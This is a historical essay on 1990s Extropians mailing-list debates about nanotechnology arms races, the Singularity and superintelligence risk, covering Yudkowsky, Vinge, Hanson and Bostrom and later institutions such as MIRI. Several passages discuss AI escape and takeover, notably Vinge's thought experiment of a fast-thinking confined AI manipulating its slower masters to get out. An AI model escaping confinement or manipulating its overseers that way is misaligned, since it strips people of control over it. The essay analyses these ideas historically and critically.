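The archive fits Yudkowsky's memory fairly well. "Spears versus shields" has the right date and subject, but Sandberg raised the nuclear objection there, in the exchange with Dai, and Yudkowsky's essay names neither the thread nor the list. "Nanotech Arms Race" is too late, because by then Yudkowsky was arguing from the conclusion he remembered reaching. A post in "Major Technologies" quotes him recalling an earlier debate on "red goo vs. blue goo" (blue goo being the defensive kind) in which he had made the point about nuclear weapons. That debate therefore took place before January 1999, as he remembered.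 The posts cannot confirm that it was when he first saw humanity as at risk, since that depends on his memory of his own thoughts ten years later.

### AI before assemblers

In his post of 5 January, Yudkowsky, then 19, wrote that humanity's main hope of survival was "a quick kill via AI". His argument, put together from several posts, has four premises:

1. Somebody will build assemblers before long, and nobody can prevent it.
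2. With assemblers, attack beats defence.
3. A superintelligence could end the danger.
4. People who work on AI now can make it arrive sooner, and perhaps before the assemblers.

If all four are true, AI researchers should hurry. The argument also needs AI to be less dangerous than the nanotechnology it would forestall.

Dan Clemmensen disputed the order of events in the first premise. He thought nanotechnology without superintelligence was "essentially impossible", and asked why anyone who agreed would bother to discuss attack and defence. If he was right, AI would come first without anyone having to hurry. Brown had supported this view with the example of a computer ordered to gather two million comets and throw them at the Earth. He wrote that it would have to invent spacecraft, program the robots and solve unforeseen problems, so it would already have the abilities of a human engineering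 team. Lorrey thought simple instructions would be enough. The comet example is strong for grand projects, but goo only has to copy itself, and Drexler had expected simple replicators to have no intelligence.

Brown took a middle position. Humans might build an assembler without superintelligence, but they would then have to design every product themselves. A diamond shovel would be easy to design, while a robot that built nuclear weapons might cost billions of dollars in research. As design costs fell, uploading, AI and cheap space travel would arrive. Military nanotechnology would too, but "with a price tag", so the result would look more like an ordinary arms race than a sudden catastrophe. He saw arguments for a transition lasting anywhere from a few minutes to a few decades.

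Some subscribers feared that a small laboratory with assemblers could take over the world, which Hanson found hard to take seriously. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) grouped all-purpose "genie nanotech" with space colonies and private law as dreams in which some part of the economy hardly depends on the rest. He argued that a worldwide division of labour had made people rich, and that they would not give it up soon. This argument bears on how quickly one group could pull ahead, but it applies less to a replicator that lives on sunlight and soil, which would need no trading partners once it existed.

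The second premise was the subject of the debate over shields, and Yudkowsky pushed it further than anyone. In June 1999 he wrote that a free society with nanotechnology could not last, because any research laboratory would be able to make either military goo or a computer far more capable than a human mind. It would soon end in death or in the Singularity, by which he meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, a reply that August to a subscriber called den Otter, he gave a rough timetable:

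| Time after the first assembler | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Military goo |
| 6 months | Spaceship technology |
| 1 year | Active shields against gray goo |
| 2 years | A working colony on the Moon |
| 4 years | Uploading |

He expected that there would never be a shield against military goo. The figures are guesses, and Brown's point about design costs counts against all of them. But they do explain why Yudkowsky rejected both of den Otter's plans, escape into space and uploading, since on this timetable the weapons would arrive before either was possible.

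Den Otter mainly disputed the third premise. He thought a superintelligence would be a far worse weapon than nanotechnology, because goo is stupid and people can trick it or avoid it, while a superintelligence would keep inventing new ways to kill them. He saw no reason to trust an AI more than himself, so he wanted people to upload and enhance their own minds first. Yudkowsky replied that it hardly matters whether a weapon vaporises the Earth or burns it to charcoal, and that "the difference is that an AI can have a conscience". He later changed his mind about how safe it was to assume that an AI would have one.

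Den Otter also found an error in one of Yudkowsky's citations. Yudkowsky had cited a paper by Merkle for his claim that uploading would have to wait until 2040 without nanotechnology. Den Otter could not find the date in the paper. Yudkowsky checked and agreed that it was not there, adding that the paper described only how to map the brain's wiring.

The dates in this exchange make the argument depend heavily on the fourth premise. Den Otter understood Yudkowsky to expect assemblers around 2015 and AI around 2020, and Yudkowsky did not correct him. On those dates, nanotechnology would arrive about five years before AI unless somebody sped AI up. Yudkowsky planned to do so with an open-source project on the scale of Linux, the volunteer-written operating system. He also thought AI had a practical advantage over uploading, because programmers might run it secretly across many home computers,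 while uploading would need a huge laboratory or nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky ruled out trying to slow nanotechnology developers. He watched Zyvex, which was trying to build an assembler, more closely than any other company, and he thought its staff were naive about military uses. When den Otter suggested that the race was too important for good sportsmanship, Yudkowsky answered that violence against nanotechnologists would turn away possible allies and invite attacks on AI researchers. He believed he could influence only the most careful developers, so stopping them would leave the field to less careful ones.

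In *Engines*, Drexler expected automated engineering to speed up the development of assemblers, so hurrying AI might bring forward the danger as well as the protection against it. Yudkowsky expressed a similar worry when he told den Otter that any technology able to save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that a self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it so quickly that nobody could use the stages in between as weapons.

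No one had built an assembler by the end of 2015, so the first premise was wrong at least about timing. Brown disputed Yudkowsky's claims about nuclear war, nanobots and fusion, but he still found the plan attractive. When he read about the open-source AI project in January 1999, he replied, "Where do I sign up?"

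## How the list came to discuss the Singularity and AI risk

Yudkowsky and his critics disagreed about whether to speed up AI development, but nearly all of them expected machines far more intelligent than people. That expectation had several sources, including *Engines of Creation*, which many subscribers had read.

### Thinking machines in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler divided AI into "social AI," which would understand people and talk to them, and "technical AI," which would deal with the physical world and design things in it. He cared more about technical AI because an assembler can only build what someone has designed.

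Drexler estimated how fast such a machine might think by comparing its parts with those of a brain. Synapses take thousandths of a second to respond, and experimental electronic switches were already about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. The smaller gain sets the limit, so he concluded that a brain-like electronic device would work about a million times as fast as a brain. He thought engineers with molecular tools could build one by copying the brain's structure, even without a theory of thought.

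Drexler named both replicators and thinking machines as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. He expected machines to surpass living things within a few decades. But he wrote far more about gray goo, and about states that might misuse the new machines, than about an AI with aims of its own.

### Vinge and Moravec

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, began speaking about a coming "singularity" in the 1980s. In *Technological Singularity* (1993) he linked the word to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge credited the idea of runaway machine intelligence to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that could outthink any human could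 design still better machines.

Drexler had mainly described superhuman AI as an engineer that people could put to work. Vinge thought it would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought nobody could predict what would happen after it arrived, because minds that humans couldn't understand would be driving events.

According to Vinge, Drexler believed that people could confine such machines and examine their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner lock him in a house. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few of his own years. The prisoner would also need a door or a gullible guard, but masters who want useful results have to read what he sends them, which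 gives him a chance to influence them.

Vinge called a merely faster mind "weakly superhuman", a term that covers most of what Drexler had calculated. He expected something stranger to follow, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He had hoped that enhancing human minds would be a clearly safer route, but he feared it would create "a rather sinister elite". Den Otter later argued on the list that enhancement was safer.

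Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) offered a timetable for AI based on ordinary computers. He estimated the brain's computing power from the retina and extended the trend in hardware prices to predict when machines would match it. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that this was ten to forty years away. On that view, AI did not depend on assemblers. Moravec also welcomed the prospect that intelligent robots would succeed humanity, and thought of them as its children. He knew Drexler's work, having reviewed *Engines* in *Technology Review* (*Book Review*, 1986).

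### AI by brute force

Yudkowsky combined these ideas in November 1996, in an open letter to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. In *Nanotechnology* (1996), he assumed that a brain needs 10^17 operations per second, that existing computers managed 10^12, and that their power doubled every eighteen months. Closing a gap of 10^5 takes about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years, which leads to 2021. After that, computers as capable as human researchers would design their own successors, and each doubling would take half as long as the one before:

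18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months

Yudkowsky arrived at "approximately 2025" for the Singularity through a calculation in which computing power, in theory, becomes infinite after three years. He expected the Singularity to come before nanotechnology was familiar. He also called the arguments "totally implausible" as they stood, because real growth runs into limits and because he had left out any improvement in the quality of thought.

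If programmers did not know how to write an intelligent program, they might instead use the enormous computing power of nanocomputers to search for one. For example, they could run a large population of programs, keep those that did best at some set of tasks, vary them and repeat. Hall had already explained in *Extropy* why molecular computers should be fast enough to make a search on this scale conceivable.

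On 15 March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote to a subscriber who hoped to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology. He thought the effort was hopeless in the long run, but asked the subscriber to delay the war until a couple of years after the first nanocomputers were built, and to get those computers to a few AI researchers, including Yudkowsky himself.

| Operations per second | Bytes of memory | What Yudkowsky expected to do with it |
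|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 10^14 | The least he could work with |
| 10^21 | 10^16 | Brute force, with 100 times human capacity at 100 times human speed |
| 10^24 | 10^19 | Run an evolving population |

He described the second row as "an order of magnitude" above the first, but his two factors of 100 make it 10,000 times as fast. The third row amounts to a thousand machines of the second kind.

This argument tied AI closely to Drexler's technology, since whoever had assemblers could make nanocomputers and might soon have AI as well. It was wrong about the hardware, as supercomputers passed 10^17 operations per second in 2018 with ordinary silicon chips. Yudkowsky also did not mention in the post that the method was dangerous because a programmer who breeds minds by their test scores may have no idea what goals the winner has.

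### The 1998 discussion

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). They included Drexler, Moravec, Minsky, Good and the physicist Freeman Dyson, as well as regulars of the magazine and the list such as More, Szabo, Finney, Sandberg, Bostrom, Clemmensen and Yudkowsky. Thirteen sent comments and Vinge replied. Anyone could then join the discussion on the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998.

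More and Hanson disputed Vinge's timing. Vinge expected progress to speed up because computers could run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson replied that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, answered that computers might still account for too little of the world's thinking to matter, but could account for most of it within a few decades. Hanson granted the possibility but calculated that the economy might then only double every two years, growing about 41 percent a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards but still slower than the runaway growth Vinge described.

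Hanson also criticized Yudkowsky's calculation of shrinking doubling times. He pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without making computers improve three times as fast, and that nobody would expect twice as many chip designers to halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation only as an illustration of feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology and smarter minds. He deferred to Drexler on the hardware, writing that he was "assured of the existence of fast infrastructures by Dr. Drexler". He relied on his own judgment about the software, and thought he could build a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years if he had a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

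Hanson's objections show that faster processors and more researchers have not produced explosive growth by themselves. The objections are weaker when applied to a machine that can do everything a researcher does, because no one had ever been able to copy researchers. Yudkowsky had no evidence for his five-year estimate beyond confidence in his own ability.

Finney also responded to the common claim that humans could no more understand posthumans than insects can understand humans. He replied that insects do predict humans in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly flees from any large animal, which helps it escape people with nets, and lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. People might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts. This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing at all can be known about posthumans, but insects evolved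 their habits through countless deaths, and humans would be meeting posthumans for the first time.

When pressed for specifics, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than anything before. He considered a very sudden takeoff the most likely outcome and no Singularity at all the second most likely, because programmers might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

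Yudkowsky summed up the two weeks in mock King James English. In his account, each man saw the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Drexler, who was used to working in nanoseconds, spoke of high-speed minds and complete control over matter.

### Would a superintelligence be good?

Vinge had written that human extinction was possible, and some subscribers agreed but saw no reason to act on it. Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, acknowledged that a superintelligence could end all human life but advised readers not to worry, since it would do so "only after due consideration". He also argued for haste, because if the superintelligence was going to be bad, delay would not help, and if it was going to be good, people it could have saved would die in the meantime. He thought trying to design a good one was futile because a rival would finish first or the machine would outgrow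 its design. The argument for haste works only if nothing the builders do affects the result, yet Clemmensen also feared that early collaborators with racist or fascist aims might make the system "do something weird" for a while.

Yudkowsky had a more elaborate reason for confidence, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays he wrote in 2008 about his mistakes. In 1997 he had reasoned that life either has a meaning or has none. If *p* is the probability that it has one, then for any action:

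expected value = *p* × (value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so he ignored it and considered only the case in which life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning, so he argued that people should build a superintelligence that could. In his view, anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity was saying either that wiping out humanity would be right, or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong.

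He later identified the error as his unstated assumption that an argument able to compel any mind must be what humans mean by "right". A perfectly rational machine might find no such argument, and it would then do whatever its design led it to do.

Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky on the list in December 1998. Yudkowsky (1998) had written that superintelligent beings would be bound by moral reasoning if it was sound, and that if they weren't, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom agreed about the problem. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence that would make wickedness impossible. The next day Bostrom (1998) explained that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good", but that its builders would still have to give it the right values. Yudkowsky thought this was "exactly the wrong answer". Bostrom's position has held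 up much better. He had separated knowing what is good from wanting it, and he later developed this distinction into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

Billy Brown objected on political grounds. Yudkowsky had told Brown he would trust an AI over any human. Brown answered that he did not trust any single being with unlimited power. He preferred a Singularity brought about by many individuals of nearly equal strength who could restrain one another. This would protect people even if nobody solved the moral question, provided that no one became much more powerful than the rest.

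Yudkowsky did not change his mind during these exchanges. By his account in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, his first doubt came in 2000 and seemed minor. It occurred to him that people, including Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He did not want to deceive Atkins, so he began to think about how to write a fallback morality into an AI. He still saw this as a patch on a sound theory, but in working on it he considered for the first time how a programmer would specify values.

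He recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that the full reversal came some time after 2002, though he was unsure of his dates. While writing a science-fiction story, he imagined an unthinking physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He realised that intelligence also narrows the range of outcomes, and that its power to steer events is separate from the outcome it steers towards. He then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

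These are recollections, but the archived posts confirm what he believed in 1998 and show that Bostrom had told him why it was wrong. By his account, the debate over nanotechnology played no part in this second change, and he came to fear AI only when he tried to work out how to build a safe one.

### New lists, an institute and two papers

Some subscribers wanted a place with less argument. In September 1998 den Otter proposed preparing for the Singularity by acquiring wealth and setting up a research centre. In *Singularity mailing list*, den Otter (1998) told the Extropians that Mitchell Porter had responded by creating a list about superintelligence.

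Yudkowsky then started a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He announced it to the Extropians in *LIST* (1999), and called their list "as much as anything, the original parent" of his. His covering note of 5 April gives the launch date as 11 April 1999; the charter mistakenly says 11 March. He wanted tycoons and AI researchers to join, approved each member himself, and banned general discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality. The ban makes sense if one expects a superintelligence to settle moral questions. ONElist, which hosted the group, became part of Yahoo Groups, and Yahoo closed that service in 2020.

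A later list, SL4, was named after the highest "shock level" on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future people could consider calmly. Some Extropians also posted there. In January 2002 Clemmensen lamented on the list that he had lost his 1996 essay, and the novelist Damien Broderick, another Extropian, reposted it for him. Discussion later moved to blogs, including LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009. SL4 survives as an archive on the website of Wei Dai, who had argued for nanotech armour in 1998.

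Yudkowsky and Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, when Yudkowsky was signing his posts as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of Foresight. The organisation began by trying to build a superintelligence, later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and by 2025 was campaigning for an international halt to such work. That year Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* cites living organisms as evidence of what an AI might engineer, much as Drexler had cited ribosomes. MIRI also published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about how fast AI would improve itself.

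Hall's "Ethics for Machines" (2000) came more from Foresight's circle than from the list. He thanked people at a Foresight gathering called "Confronting Singularity" for comments on a draft. When the Foresight Institute announced the final version, it said that Drexler strongly recommended the paper and asked readers whether Hall should expand it into a book. He did so in *Beyond AI* (2007), where he argued for giving machines a conscience.

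In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom defined them as risks that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He included the misuse of nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence. He had raised both subjects on the list, the first in his 1997 question about active shields and the second in his exchange with Yudkowsky. In the paper he thanked Hanson, Atkins and Mark Gubrud for comments, as well as an audience at a Foresight gathering. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. Researchers still use his term "existential risk".

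### The dispute over lineage

Tabarrok, who read the archive in 2023, was constantly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI the Extropians had covered by 1996. He counted Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Drexler and Minsky among their prominent members and credited the group with wide influence on online intellectual culture. The posts support his description of the first three as members. The term fits Drexler and Minsky less well, since writing for a magazine or receiving an invitation from Hanson is different from belonging to the movement. The early date of these discussions also doesn't prove that they influenced later writers. Comments on the LessWrong timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* note that publications on the subject go back many decades, so later writers could have learned the same ideas from Good or thought of them independently.

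In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres gave a more hostile account of transhumanism's origins. Their acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share people and ideals, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom had instead traced transhumanism to the rational humanism of Newton, Locke, Kant and others.

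Gebru and Torres are right that these movements shared people. The Singularitarian charter supports part of their case about the race to build AI, because Yudkowsky openly sought rich backers to bring on superintelligence quickly. The eugenic ancestry is harder to find in the list's arguments about AI. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist, but Hanson, Finney and Yudkowsky argued about processor speeds and economic growth and said little about heredity.

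In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to earlier versions of the critique, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and objecting that it left out transhumanists on the political left. The second objection is fair for the wider movement, but less so for the Extropians. *Superlative Summary* (2007) is part of an exchange with a critic of transhumanism. In it, a correspondent who defended some of the movement's aims still agreed that libertarian ideologues were common in the movement and frustrating to deal with.

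Members of the supposed bundle also disagreed about AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky held opposite views in 1998 on whether a superintelligence would be good, and Hanson never accepted Yudkowsky's timetable. Drexler later questioned a view of AI that many of them had shared. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk to effective altruists, he argued that early thinkers had extrapolated from human minds because they had so little real AI to study, and that people should now revise their expectations based on the systems engineers had built.
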